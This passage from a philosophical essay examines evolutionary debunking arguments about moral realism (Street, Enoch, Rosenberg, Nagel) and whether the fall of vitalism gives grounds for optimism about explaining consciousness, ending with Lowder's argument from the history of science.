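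The redundancy argument works for demons. People believed in possession because it seemed to explain how the possessed behaved, so a better explanation removed the reason for the belief. But nobody's reason for believing that burning cats is wrong is that it explains something. To conclude from redundancy that morality is an illusion, Ruse and Wilson need Harman's first step, that a belief can be supported only by what it helps explain.

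Their examples also show that a belief can have an evolutionary origin and still be true. They list fear of snakes among the evolved biases, and some snakes are dangerous. People can confirm this by counting bites and analysing venom, without relying on the fear. There is no obvious way to check whether cannibalism is wrong without relying on moral judgement, so the second argument is harder to answer than the first.

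### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned that problem into a careful argument. Her target is realism, which she defines as the view that some truths about what is good, or what people have reason to do, hold independently of everything that anyone values or would value on reflection. In outline:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
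2. A realist must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths, or that it led people towards them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of what people value is probably off track, and only a huge coincidence could have prevented this.
4. If it led people towards them, our ancestors must have left more descendants because they grasped these truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
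5. So a realist cannot give a good account of how evolution and moral truth are related.

For the first step, Street lists judgements common to most times and places, for example that people owe more to their own children than to strangers and should return a kindness. She then reverses each one. As we would expect if selection had been at work, no society is built on the idea that a kindness is a reason to harm whoever did it. She thinks selection acted indirectly, by favouring simple tendencies to feel that some act is called for. Chimpanzees seem to share these tendencies, which later shaped explicit moral judgements in humans. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's babies, and women might not hold it against them.

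Street compares the third step to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. One objection is that people can steer by reasoning. Street replies that people can only test moral judgements against other moral judgements. If all their moral judgements came from an influence unrelated to the truth, so did the ones they use as tests.

For the fourth step, Street compares two explanations of why parents think they should care for their children. On the tracking account, the belief is true, and knowing it helped our ancestors. On the adaptive link account, parents who held the belief looked after their children, and more of the children survived. The second is simpler, because it doesn't mention moral truth. It also explains attitudes that many people now reject, such as the belief that outsiders deserve worse treatment, and the truth of that belief can't be why it spread.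 Knowing a truth also isn't always useful. An animal that notices a predator may escape, but most animals would gain nothing from detecting radio waves, and Street asks how detecting independent moral facts would have helped our ancestors.

Some realists identify goodness with a natural property, which is a more ordinary thing for evolution to have led people to track. Street replies that people have to rely on their existing moral judgements to work out which natural property goodness is, so the same problem arises for those judgements. Railton's account of a person's good avoids this problem, but only because it ties that good to the person's own desires, so Street doesn't count it as realism.

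Street's argument doesn't depend on evolution. She says that any good causal explanation of what people value, from history or upbringing for example, would raise the same problem if it made no use of independent moral truths. She uses science to reject moral truths that are independent of us, but she doesn't conclude that nothing is valuable. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes, but creatures then began to value things, and what is valuable depends on what they value. On her view, people can still make moral mistakes. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that judgement would not survive a comparison with the rest of their own values.

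### A third factor

Several realists reply that evolution could have led people to moral truths without tracking them, because some third thing is connected to both our moral beliefs and the moral truths. David Enoch suggests that this third thing is survival. Selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive, and survival is usually good, so these attitudes were often correct. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Erik Wielenberg suggests that it is our cognitive faculties. He thinks being able to reason gives a creature rights and also lets it believe that it has them, so anyone who can wonder whether they have rights does have them, and it is no coincidence that their belief in those rights is true.

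Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, evolution led people to mostly correct values by making them enjoy what they needed and value what they enjoyed. If that assumption is false, on this argument, most people's values are badly wrong, and a realist should accept the sceptical result. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma gives realists no new reason to worry about moral knowledge.

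These replies explain the match, but they rely on moral claims, such as that survival is good, which evolution has presumably led people to believe. Street's lion-like people could likewise say that it is good to kill another man's babies, that selection favoured men who thought so, and that their values are therefore reliable. If this kind of reply works as well for them as for us, it doesn't show that either group is right.

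But Street needs a moral claim too. To say that what helps reproduction and what is good would match only by coincidence, she has to assume something about what is good. If no moral judgement is allowed, she can't know that the boat has missed Bermuda. This seems to leave her with a weaker conclusion than the one she wants. Third-factor replies show that realists can hold a consistent set of beliefs about evolution and value, but they give someone who doubts those values no reason to accept them. (A few philosophers defend the tracking account itself, as does Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, who argues that the main objections to it are flawed.)

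### Rosenberg's nihilism and the norms of science

Rosenberg, who thinks that the success of physics settles what reality contains, starts from much the same evidence as Street and ends with nihilism. Nearly everyone, he argues, shares a core of moral principles, which natural selection must have favoured because they affected survival. It would be remarkable if these principles also happened to be true. Rosenberg doubts that selection favoured them because they are true, since he thinks it is bad at picking out truths. He also denies that they are true because selection favoured them, since it favoured hostility to strangers too. So he gives up the idea that they are true. He calls his view "nice nihilism", because evolution made most people fairly kind, and he doesn't expect them to stop being kind when they learn that there are no moral facts.

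Street would accept most of this and still say that cruelty is wrong because of what people value. To reach nihilism, Rosenberg has to add that moral truths can't depend on our attitudes. That is a claim about what people mean by "wrong", and it doesn't follow from physics or biology.

Another reply, the companions in guilt argument, is that scientists rely on norms too. Terence Cuneo points out that "you ought to believe what the evidence supports" has the same features that make moral facts look suspicious. It seems to apply to people whether they like it or not, and it doesn't cause anything. If those features show that nothing is morally wrong, they also show that nobody ought to believe in evolution. Hilary Putnam gives an example from physics. In 1922 Alfred North Whitehead published a theory of gravity that agreed with Einstein's on all the observations then available. Physicists preferred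 Einstein's, though it took about fifty years for anyone to find an observation that could decide between them. They judged Einstein's theory simpler and more plausible, and these are value judgements, though not moral ones.

The debunking arguments themselves depend on standards for belief and explanation. Harman's first step is a rule about what people should believe. Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it is simpler. The claim that physical explanations have "done better" in the past also depends on some standard of what makes an explanation good.

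Rosenberg's best answer is that norms of evidence only describe what works. Mabee (2021), in *Integral Humanism and the Poverty of Scientism*, quotes him as calling scientific method "the most effective route to knowledge", which is a claim about means to an end. Astronomers' methods predict eclipses and astrologers' methods don't, and a nihilist can say so without holding that anybody ought to care about eclipses. This answer defends most of science, but it works less well for simplicity, because Whitehead's and Einstein's theories made the same successful predictions when physicists chose between them. Smart's case against dualism also rests on simplicity, and a physicalist who treats the preference for simple theories as a mere habit can't expect it to persuade a dualist.

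Street instead thinks that her dilemma also applies to reasons for belief, so these too would depend on our attitudes. The 2011 Harvard course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* reports the common response that this is "crazy talk". Her view may be wrong, but it is consistent, since it treats both kinds of norm alike. The companions in guilt argument is much more damaging to someone who says that the norms of evidence are objective facts but that moral facts can't exist because they would be norms.

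### Nagel runs the argument backwards

Nagel agrees with Street that realism about value and a purely Darwinian account of our moral judgements can't both be true. In his 2012 book he keeps realism and rejects the purely Darwinian account. His main example is pain, which he thinks is really bad and not just something that people hate. Natural selection can explain why animals avoid injury, but the badness of pain plays no part in that explanation. He infers that the explanation leaves something out, and suggests that nature may have had some tendency to produce creatures who can recognise value.

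Nagel's reasoning is valid. When two claims conflict, one can give up either, and Nagel is surer that pain is bad than that biologists have the whole story about how people came to judge it bad. But Street also thinks that pain is bad. Nagel has to be sure that it would be bad independently of anyone's attitudes, which is a philosophical theory and much less certain than the badness of a toothache. Street also questions whether the example fits. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it, and it is hard to see why that sensation is still bad for them. If minding it is part of what makes it a pain, then its badness depends on an attitude after all. A realist can answer that disliking a sensation is not a judgement about value, and that only independence from such judgements matters. That answer saves a form of realism,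 but it also removes most of the reason for thinking that the evolutionary explanation needs a supplement.

### What a complete science of moral belief would leave open

Suppose researchers could fully explain why nearly everyone condemns cruelty, in terms of genes, childhood and the activity of particular neurons, and could predict who would condemn what. Moral realists, nihilists and subjectivists (who hold that moral truths depend on people's attitudes) could all accept the explanation. Each would need a further premise to get from it to their own view.

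| View | Is cruelty wrong? | What it needs besides the science |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes, whatever anyone thinks of it | A reason to believe in moral facts even if they don't explain moral beliefs, or evidence that they do |
| Subjectivism | Yes, because of what people value or would value on reflection | The claim that this is all that moral truth amounts to |
| Nihilism | No, and neither is anything else | The claim that moral truths would have to be independent of attitudes, and a reason to deny that any such truths exist |

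The science would still affect particular moral beliefs. Someone who learns that their horror of incest comes from sharing a nursery has a reason to reconsider whether it is wrong for adult siblings who grew up apart to have sex if they have no children. Their answer will depend on whether they think an act can be wrong if it harms nobody, and the research on kibbutzim doesn't settle that question.

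Illusionists about consciousness try to explain why we believe in felt experience without accepting that it exists, as nihilists do with wrongness. Besides explaining the belief, both need a reason to think it is false or unsupported. Nihilism is much easier to state without apparent contradiction, because an act can seem wrong without being wrong, as everyone who has changed their mind on a moral question accepts, whereas many philosophers think that seeming to be in pain already is being in pain. Nihilists also have more of the explanation they need, since biologists have worked out in some detail how natural selection can favour co-operation, and illusionists have little to match this. But nihilism is harder to live by, since a nihilist deciding whether to report a friend's crime still has to ask what to do, while an illusionist with a headache can take an aspirin like anyone else.

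## Was life once as puzzling as consciousness is now?

Physicalists who can't yet say how the brain produces experience often reply that people were once in the same position about life. In a recorded lecture from 1996, the philosopher John Searle said, "We've been in this situation before in the history of science." Many people had thought that nobody could explain life in chemical terms, so they posited a life force. Then biochemists learned far more about the mechanisms, and Searle thinks it is now hard even to see why life seemed so puzzling. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, quotes the lecture because it spells out a comparison that other writers usually make only in passing.

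If the comparison between life and consciousness is good, it supports the optimist's view more than the examples of planets and magnets combined. It would be a case where intelligent people were sure that no mechanism could ever explain something, and mechanisms turned out to explain it.

### An imaginary vitalist and a dark universe

Vitalists believe that living things depend on a principle or force not found in non-living matter. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) invents a vitalist who lectures molecular biologists. The vitalist tells them that the easy problems of life are explaining reproduction, growth, metabolism, self-repair and immune defence, which may take another century. The hard problem, on this view, is explaining life itself, since we can imagine something that does all of this and isn't alive. Dennett thinks the vitalist can't really imagine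 this, and that claiming to imagine it doesn't make it possible. The speech closely copies Chalmers's division between the easy problems of consciousness and the hard one. Chalmers agrees that the vitalist is confused, so Dennett asks him for a reason to think that Chalmers himself isn't confused in the same way.

Dennett's other example, the study of vision, comes from real science. Brain researchers used to treat vision as if the eyes sent a picture to a screen somewhere in the middle of the brain, where the work of understanding it could begin. Anyone who put off "perception" until the picture had arrived was inventing a hard problem. Visual analysis starts in the retina, and once researchers have described all the stages, no separate act of perceiving is left to explain. Dennett expects that the redness of red will likewise need no separate explanation.

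The philosopher Paul Churchland preferred the example of light. His 1996 article "The Rediscovery of Light" imagines a critic who rejects Maxwell's theory that light is electromagnetic waves, using the arguments that philosophers now use about consciousness. The critic says that we can conceive of a universe full of such waves in which everything is dark, and that a blind physicist could know everything about the waves and still not know what light is. These arguments look about as good as the ones about consciousness, yet light is electromagnetic waves.

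Churchland had made the historical point two years earlier, in a review of a book by Searle for the London Review of Books. To common sense, light seems utterly unlike electric and magnetic fields oscillating a million billion times a second. He also found a mistake about heat in an early microwave cookbook, which said that microwaves shake the water molecules in food and that this creates friction, which "in turn, creates heat". But the motion of the molecules already is the heat. Churchland thinks Searle makes the same mistake about pain when he says that brain processes cause experiences without being identical to them.

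### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answered these comparisons in 1997, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*. Critics of physicalism already hold that consciousness is unlike everything else, so the failure of a similar argument about life or light counts against them only if those problems really were similar. Chalmers thinks they weren't. Vitalists wanted to know how a merely physical system could organise itself, adapt and reproduce. They did not ask why these activities came with life as well, and Chalmers thinks this is why Dennett had to imagine a vitalist who did. Once biologists found mechanisms that do these things, nothing puzzling was left. With consciousness, both the functions and the experience need explaining from the start.

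Chalmers treats heat in the same way. Heat needed explaining in four respects: it expands metals, starts fires, passes from one body to another and feels hot. The first three are functions, and the molecular theory guarantees them, because any world with the same molecules doing the same things would contain them too. The fourth is an experience, which physicists set aside, as Swinburne had pointed out. Chalmers thinks they were right to leave it for a theory of consciousness, but anyone working on that theory can't set it aside again.

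The same goes for light, and Chalmers sees what makes Churchland's parody persuasive. The blind physicist lacks the experience of seeing, and the dark universe makes sense only as one where the waves travel as usual and nobody sees anything. So Churchland's imaginary critic was complaining about an experience all along. If Churchland says he meant some other property of light, separate from its behaviour and from how it looks, nobody has any reason to believe in that property.

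These replies rely on a general claim that when we observe something outside ourselves, we can observe only its structure and what it does. If it had some further property that affected nothing, we could never know, so a hard problem about an external object can't arise. Our own experience is different because we don't learn about it by observing it from the outside.

Dennett denies that there is anything to experience beyond functions. When he examines his own consciousness, he finds delight and dismay, sinking feelings of foreboding, the ability to be moved to tears by a memory, and the inability to hold more than a few things in mind at once. He classes all of these as functions or dispositions to perform them. If we subtract them, he says, nothing is left except "a weird conviction (in some people)" that something is. Chalmers replies that the list omits the most obvious items, such as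 the look of the scene in front of one's eyes. He adds that even if the subtraction left nothing worth calling consciousness, it wouldn't follow that consciousness is only functions. A colour without its hue may not be worth calling a colour, but colours also have brightness and saturation, so it doesn't follow that a colour is only its hue.

Churchland's answer to the point about heat, in the London Review of Books, was that the theory of molecular motion also leaves out the effects of heat on Peru's GNP, and nobody concludes that Peru's economy is non-physical. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that something can't be physical if a theory leaves it out. But it doesn't address what Chalmers says is special about experience, because a country's output consists of what people make and do, which is again a function. Chalmers has the better argument about light, but his claim about the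 vitalists is historical and needs checking.

### What vitalists actually believed

The word "vitalist" covers people who had little in common. Wolfe (2011), in *From substantival to functional vitalism and beyond*, divides them into three groups. Substantival vitalists believed in a real extra force or entity. Functional vitalists only wanted models that described living bodies better than the mechanical ones did. Attitudinal vitalists, such as the twentieth-century historian of medicine Georges Canguilhem, see vitalism mainly as a stance that anyone studying living things needs to take.

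The first people to call themselves vitalists were physicians at Montpellier in the late eighteenth century, and they belong mostly to the functional group. One of them, Théophile de Bordeu, compared the body to a swarm of bees hanging from a branch. Each bee acts for itself, yet together they form a fairly solid mass, and if a few let go or pull too hard, the whole swarm is disturbed. In the same way, Bordeu thought, health is the harmony of the organs and illness is its disturbance. He didn't think that life was a further fact beyond this cooperation, so Dennett's vitalist would have puzzled him too.

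Some earlier writers had a different reason for not finding life puzzling. Margaret Cavendish, a seventeenth-century philosopher discussed in Wolfe's *Vitalism in early modern medical and philosophical thought*, thought that all matter senses and knows, so that rhubarb "acts wisely in Purging". She didn't have to explain how dead matter comes alive, because she thought no matter was dead. Her view is closer to that of a panpsychist such as Goff than to belief in a vital force.

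The substantival vitalists are the real test of whether life was once as puzzling as consciousness is now. The German physician Georg Ernst Stahl sounded just like Dennett's vitalist when he complained in the early 1700s that in the mechanical theories of the body, "Life was never mentioned nor defined". But his own theory was that the soul makes the lungs breathe, the heart beat and the stomach digest, so he thought the mechanical theories lacked a cause for what the body does. A century later, the anatomist Xavier Bichat and the chemist Justus Liebig believed in vital forces that LaPorte compares with gravity. They thought these forces arose from the way matter is organised, without any spirit.

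Lord Kelvin, who helped to found thermodynamics, is a favourite example, used by Yudkowsky among others, of a great scientist who was wrong about life. In an 1892 article on the dissipation of energy, Kelvin wrote that the influence of life on matter was infinitely beyond any scientific inquiry so far. He meant life's power to direct the motions of particles, which he saw in human free will and in the growth of one generation of plants after another from a single seed. In 1903 he recalled a country walk on which he and Liebig had discussed what chemistry can do. Kelvin had asked whether the grass and flowers around them grew by mere chemical forces, and Liebig had said no, no more than a botany book describing them could.

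The embryologist Hans Driesch had the best evidence of any vitalist. In the 1880s Wilhelm Roux had killed one of the two cells of a divided frog egg with a hot needle, and the other cell developed into half an embryo. This suggested that an egg is a machine whose parts each build their own piece of the animal. In 1891 Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin egg, and each grew into a whole larva. Half a machine doesn't rebuild itself as a smaller complete machine, so Driesch concluded that no machine could control the embryo's development. He attributed that control to a non-spatial agent he called entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle. He thought it supplied no energy but could hold back chemical reactions that would otherwise take place.

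Every step of this argument is about what matter can and can't do. Driesch was wrong, but experiments could settle his question, which was very different from asking why development feels like anything or why it should count as life. So far the history supports Chalmers.

### Garrett and the case of Nehemiah Grew

The philosopher Brian Garrett disagrees. In *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness* (2006), he defends Dennett's claim that if Chalmers's argument proved that consciousness is irreducible, a parallel argument would prove vitalism. He thinks the analogy has merit and that we should therefore be sceptical of the argument about consciousness.

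This requires a vitalist who thought that no amount of mechanism, however well it worked, would add up to life. Nehemiah Grew, an English physician who helped found the study of plant anatomy, comes close. In *Cosmologia Sacra* (1701), he argued that neither mixing matter nor arranging it could produce life. In his view, the parts of a watch are no more alive when properly assembled than when they lie in a heap. Nor can an ear hear just by being an organ, and connecting it to nerves, and the nerves to a brain, only adds body to body.

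Grew thinks that more mechanism is the wrong sort of thing to explain life, and Chalmers thinks the same about experience. Chalmers is therefore too confident when he says that there never was a hard problem of life, even for vitalists, because Grew seems to have felt one.

But Grew's best example is hearing. He counted sensation and thought as forms of life, and connecting an ear to a brain doesn't obviously produce the experience of a sound. We now call this the hard problem of consciousness. His only other example, the watch, is weak. An assembled watch keeps time and a heap of parts doesn't, so if being alive is also a matter of doing things, assembling the parts in the right way could be enough. Much of what made Grew's argument convincing was probably consciousness, which biologists haven't explained.

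Grew wasn't unusual in mixing the two subjects. According to LaPorte, vitalists kept citing sensation and consciousness as evidence for their view until the end of the controversy, and both were still among the main arguments in L. Richmond Wheeler's 1939 history of vitalism. Driesch relied heavily on human freedom, and Kelvin relied on it in part. Vitalists who argued from sensation and consciousness were asking the same question as Searle, how nerve cells could produce feelings. LaPorte points out that if biochemists had answered it, Searle's problem would already be solved and he would not need an analogy with life.

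### The urea legend and how vitalism ended

Many textbooks date the end of vitalism to Wöhler's synthesis of urea in 1828, the event behind Pigliucci's phrase "urea moment". According to EncycloReader, the historian of science Peter Ramberg calls this story the Wöhler Myth and traces it to a popular history of chemistry from 1931 that paid little attention to accuracy. That book may have made the story dramatic, but the basic claim is much older. LaPorte quotes the chemist and historian Hermann Kopp, who wrote in 1843 that Wöhler's discovery had destroyed the accepted distinction between organic and inorganic bodies.

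Other chemists were less impressed. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading chemist of the day, decided that urea must not be a fully organic compound. Another problem was that Wöhler had got his cyanate, one of the starting materials, from animal horn, so it might still have contained some contribution from a living thing. Wöhler raised a similar doubt himself. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe avoided this problem with another compound, acetic acid, by making it from purely inorganic materials. Wolfe notes that historians came to call the urea story a "chemical legend", and that Berzelius went on writing about vital forces after 1828.

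Vitalism lasted so long because vitalists could give up one claim and keep another. After chemists had made organic compounds in flasks, Louis Pasteur could still argue that fermentation needs living cells. No single experiment settled the dispute, and scientists took well over a century to reject the main claims.

| What vitalists thought ordinary physics and chemistry could not do | What undermined the claim |
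|---|---|
| Make organic compounds | Chemists made urea in 1828, acetic acid in 1845 and many others in the 1850s |
| Ferment sugar without living cells | In 1897 Eduard Buchner fermented it with juice pressed from ground-up yeast |
| Account for the heat of an animal's body | In the 1890s Max Rubner found that the heat a dog gives off matches the energy it gets from food, to within about one per cent |
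| Build a whole animal from part of an embryo | Twentieth-century embryologists found that each early cell carries a full set of genes and that cells signal to one another |
| Produce one generation after another from a single seed | Biologists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 and the genetic code by 1966 |

Every entry on the left is something that living things do, which is why it was possible to answer the vitalists. LaPorte uses digestion to make the point that Gertler makes with ice cubes. Anyone who knows the chemistry of a stomach and its contents can't consistently deny that the stomach will digest the food. Pain seems different. Suppose doctors met a wounded soldier whose C-fibres (the nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally use as a stand-in for whatever underlies pain) fired normally, but who tasted beer whenever they fired. The doctors would have to revise their list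 of which experiences go with which nerve signals, but not any law about how nerves fire.

Biologists also gave up on Driesch long before anyone could explain how embryos develop. LaPorte quotes Peter and Jean Medawar, who rejected vitalism but wrote in 1983 that biologists were still far from a full theoretical understanding of development. Wolfe describes how Moritz Schlick and others in the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, argued that if the earlier physical state of an embryo fully determines what happens next, entelechy has nothing to do. Driesch would have denied that premise, so the argument depended on physiological evidence that physical causes are sufficient. But embryologists who looked for mechanisms kept finding them, while believers in entelechy had no experiments to suggest.

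Optimists about consciousness can take encouragement from this. Biologists were right to expect a mechanistic explanation of life before they had one, and neuroscientists may be right to expect one of consciousness now. But unlike neuroscientists today, embryologists in 1900 knew roughly what a successful explanation would have to identify, which was a set of causes that made the cells do what Driesch had seen them do.

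Vitalism also ended partly because the word's meaning narrowed. LaPorte lists seven claims that people called vitalism, and biologists have refuted or dropped only some of them. Many people still defend the claims that biology doesn't reduce to physics and that life is an emergent property, but none of them wants to be called a vitalist. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who held a similar view, called himself a "physical vitalist". He accepted that physics and chemistry determine everything in the body, but thought that biology had its own problems. By LaPorte's account, people kept the word only for the rejected claims, which makes the rejection of vitalism look more complete than it was.

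### Chemical bonds and the smell of ammonia

In the 1920s many philosophers and biologists looked for a position between vitalism and the view that organisms are just complicated machines. Garrett describes their debates in a chapter of Normandin and Wolfe's *Vitalism and the Scientific Image in Post-Enlightenment Life Science, 1800–2010* (2013). These emergentists thought that when matter is organised in a certain way, new properties appear that nobody could have predicted from the parts, without any extra force or soul. The philosopher Samuel Alexander said we should accept such facts with "natural piety". Garrett also mentions that many biologists of the time who were materialists about life conceded that the mind was an entirely different problem.

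C. D. Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) is the most careful statement of emergentism. As far as Broad could tell, even the behaviour of chemical compounds did not follow from the properties of their atoms. In his example, someone who knew everything about silver and chlorine separately would still have to observe silver chloride to find out how it behaves.

He then asked what would follow if he were wrong and chemistry were mechanical after all. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can see the structure of atoms and do any calculation. The archangel could work out that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them, and that the resulting gas, ammonia, contains three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom and dissolves easily in water. But the archangel couldn't work out how ammonia smells. At most, it could predict that the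 gas would cause certain changes in the lining of the nose and in the nerves behind it.

Two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. Their calculated bond strength was only about two-thirds of the measured value, but by 1933 other physicists had matched the measurement closely. Chemists still can't solve the equations exactly for larger molecules, so they rely on approximations. But few people now doubt that chemical bonding follows from physics. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin has argued that the success of quantum mechanics in explaining bonding, rather than any error in the emergentists' reasoning, ended their movement.

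Both optimists and pessimists can cite Broad. He was an unusually clear thinker who mistook a gap in the theory of his time for a gap in nature, and physicists began to close it almost as soon as he had published. That should trouble anyone who feels sure that physics can't explain some connection. But quantum mechanics hasn't helped at all to explain the smell. Although physiologists have learned a great deal about noses since 1925, Broad had already supposed that his archangel knew everything they could ever discover about them.

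The two claims also rested on different grounds. Broad thought chemistry was emergent because nobody had derived it, a reason that a better theory could remove. He thought the smell would be left over even after a perfect derivation of everything else. His mistake about chemical bonds is a good reason to distrust the inference that nobody can do something because nobody has done it yet. It is a much weaker reason to distrust his argument about smell, unless we think he was prone to seeing gaps that weren't there.

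### A mechanist who said "we will never know"

It now seems obvious that life is a matter of functions, but perhaps only because biologists succeeded in explaining it. People in 1850 might have had no idea which parts of the mystery would go away. If so, our sense that consciousness is different is very weak evidence that it is, because they might have said the same about life. This argument is probably the best defence of the analogy between life and consciousness, but the career of Emil du Bois-Reymond is good evidence against it.

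Du Bois-Reymond, a physiologist in Berlin, did as much as anyone to rid physiology of vital forces. In 1842 he and his friend Ernst Brücke swore to show that only ordinary physical and chemical forces are at work in organisms. He spent much of the 1840s detecting the electrical signals in nerves and muscles. In 1872 he lectured on the limits of natural knowledge at a meeting of German scientists and physicians in Leipzig. He said the origin of life was only an extremely difficult mechanical problem. But he thought that even someone who knew the position and motion of every atom in the brain would not understand why there is such a thing as feeling pain, tasting something sweet or smelling a rose.

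He knew about the argument from past success but thought it applied only to some questions. When scientists don't know something about the material world, he said, they can look back on their past victories and trust that they or their successors may find out. But they should say *ignorabimus*, "we will never know", about what matter and force are and how matter and force come to think. In 1880 he sorted seven riddles about the world in a similar way. He expected science to explain the origin of life eventually, but thought it could never explain the origin of sensation.

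When du Bois-Reymond first drew this distinction, nobody knew what genes were made of, and Driesch hadn't yet begun his experiments on sea urchin eggs. Du Bois-Reymond saw without hindsight that explaining life meant explaining what organisms do. He also disliked mysteries in biology, so we can't attribute his view of consciousness to a general wish to protect things from science.

Du Bois-Reymond's forecast about consciousness is still unconfirmed, and part of his reason for it was poor. He said it was forever inconceivable that atoms should care how they lie and move. Patricia Churchland rightly calls this kind of remark a report on the speaker's imagination. He also claimed that we will never know what matter is, partly because he found contradictions in the idea of an atom as a tiny, indivisible solid, but physicists later gave up that idea. Goff, who thinks that physics describes only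 what matter does, would say that du Bois-Reymond was right about matter anyway.

### How much the precedent is worth

The history of life is excellent evidence about which functions physical mechanisms can perform. Kelvin, Pasteur and Driesch were all first-rate scientists, and each said that ordinary physics and chemistry couldn't do something that they turned out to be able to do. We should therefore be very suspicious of claims that no brain mechanism could recognise a face, understand a sentence or choose between two jobs. The same goes for mental abilities that many people hold dear, such as the kind of self-control that Driesch thought only entelechy could supply.

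The same history supports a much weaker conclusion about felt experience. LaPorte concludes that the end of vitalism gives no grounds for optimism about closing the gap between brain processes and feelings. That is nearly right, but it overlooks Grew, who believed that organised matter could never be enough for life. He was wrong, at least about the parts of life that don't involve sensation. This one clear mistake is a reason to hold similar convictions less firmly. It would be a much stronger reason if many vitalists had shared Grew's view, but most were looking for a cause of growth, movement or heat.

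Dennett grants that vitalism "at least had a project", because the life force was meant to explain reproduction, metabolism and so on. He means this as a criticism of Chalmers, whose basic experiences don't explain anything else. But it also shows where his analogy between life and consciousness fails. The life force was posited to explain other things, as demons were, whereas experience is one of the things to be explained, unless Dennett is right that it is only a set of functions.

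## Are the successes a fair sample?

The scientific explanation of life is the best single precedent, but the argument from past success usually rests on a list of cases chosen by people who already know how each one turned out. A fair sample would also include theories that scientists gave up, questions they haven't answered and questions they stopped asking.

### Lowder's argument from the history of science

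The most explicit statement of the record comes from a debate about God. In The Secular Frontier's *The Evidential Argument from the History of Science (AHS)*, a post from 2012, Jeffery Jay Lowder develops an argument by the philosopher Paul Draper. His evidence, which he calls E, has two parts:

- Scientists can explain a great many natural phenomena without appealing to supernatural agents such as God, ghosts or demons.
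- Natural explanations have often replaced supernatural ones, and supernatural explanations have never replaced natural ones.

Lowder asks how probable E is on two hypotheses. Theism (T) is the view that an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect person created the universe. Naturalism (N) is the view that nothing outside the natural world affects it. He takes it for granted on both hypotheses that the universe is intelligible, and argues:

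1. E is true.
2. E is much more probable if N is true than if T is true.
3. T is not much more probable than N before we look at the evidence.
4. So, other evidence being equal, T is probably false.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. If naturalism is true, every true explanation is a natural one. If theism is true, biologists might have discovered, for example, that animals have no common ancestor, or neuroscientists might have found no correlation between minds and brains. Lowder doesn't claim to have weighed all the evidence, and he thinks that the existence of moral agents is some evidence for God.

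The theologian Randal Rauser objected that for at least fifteen hundred years theologians have held that God acts through all natural events, as their primary cause. Call this assumption A. A theist who accepts A expects natural explanations to work everywhere. Lowder answers with a rule that Draper calls the weighted average principle:

P(E given T) = P(A given T) × P(E given T and A) + P(not-A given T) × P(E given T and not-A)

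Suppose that the probability of E is 0.9 if theism and A are both true, and 0.1 if theism is true and A is false. If the probability of A given theism is 0.5, the probability of E given theism is also 0.5. If the probability of A given theism is only 0.1, the probability of E given theism falls to 0.18. So A helps the theist only to the extent that theism gave people a reason to expect A before they looked at the record.

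The rule is correct, and it applies well beyond theology, since anyone can rescue a failing theory by adding an assumption that predicts the data. But Lowder dismisses Rauser's reply too quickly. Rauser said that theologians derived A from older doctrines, such as that God is simple and outside time. Those doctrines predate modern science, so they are the kind of reason the rule requires. Lowder says only that Rauser asserted the connection without supporting it.

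Dualists about consciousness don't need any such defense, since they already expect physical explanations of planets and diseases. Some of them, the epiphenomenalists, think experiences cause nothing, and they could even accept naturalism in Lowder's sense while rejecting physicalism. Lowder counts a thing as natural if it is physical, if it is nothing but an arrangement of physical things, or if physical things fully explain its causal powers. An experience with no causal powers arguably meets the third condition, because it has none to explain.

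The argument doesn't apply to normative questions either. In *The Evidential Argument from the History of Science, Part 2* (The Secular Frontier), Lowder agrees with Rauser that the success of science doesn't show that ethical theories are false, because scientific and ethical theories were never rivals.

### A rule that admits only natural explanations

McIntosh (2023), a Christian writer, accepts both parts of E as history in *Is the History of Science Evidence for Naturalism?* but explains them differently. McIntosh points out that scientists follow methodological naturalism, the working rule that scientific explanations do not appeal to supernatural agents. If scientists consider only natural explanations, these will replace supernatural ones whether or not God exists. The probability of E was therefore already close to 1, and naturalism can't raise it much.

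The physicist Arthur Eddington illustrated this kind of mistake by imagining an ichthyologist who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

The rule explains why no scientific textbook mentions angels, but it doesn't explain why the natural theories in the textbooks help us predict eclipses and cure infections. Similarly, the net explains why the catch contains no small fish, but not why it contains so many large ones. If people had agreed to accept only astrological explanations, astrology would have had no rivals, but its predictions would still have failed. McIntosh's objection is therefore strong against the second part of E and weak against the first.

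Prasetya, in *Methodological Naturalism and Scientific Success*, tries to deal with the first part too. Scientists try out many theories and keep the ones that work, so it is no surprise that the survivors work. Prasetya adapts an example from the philosopher Kenneth Boyce about a company called Psychics-R-Us, which looks for psychics only among children because it believes they lose their powers when they grow up. A customer thinks of a three-digit number, the company asks 15,000 children to guess it, and it then presents fifteen-year-old Clara, who got it right. Clara's guess is not strong evidence that she is psychic, or that adults can't be. Likewise, Prasetya argues, if scientists select natural theories for their success, that success is not strong evidence that nothing supernatural exists.

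With a thousand possible numbers, about fifteen of the children should guess correctly by luck. But if the customer thinks of a second number, probably none of the fifteen will get it right. Good scientific theories do pass further tests like this. Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

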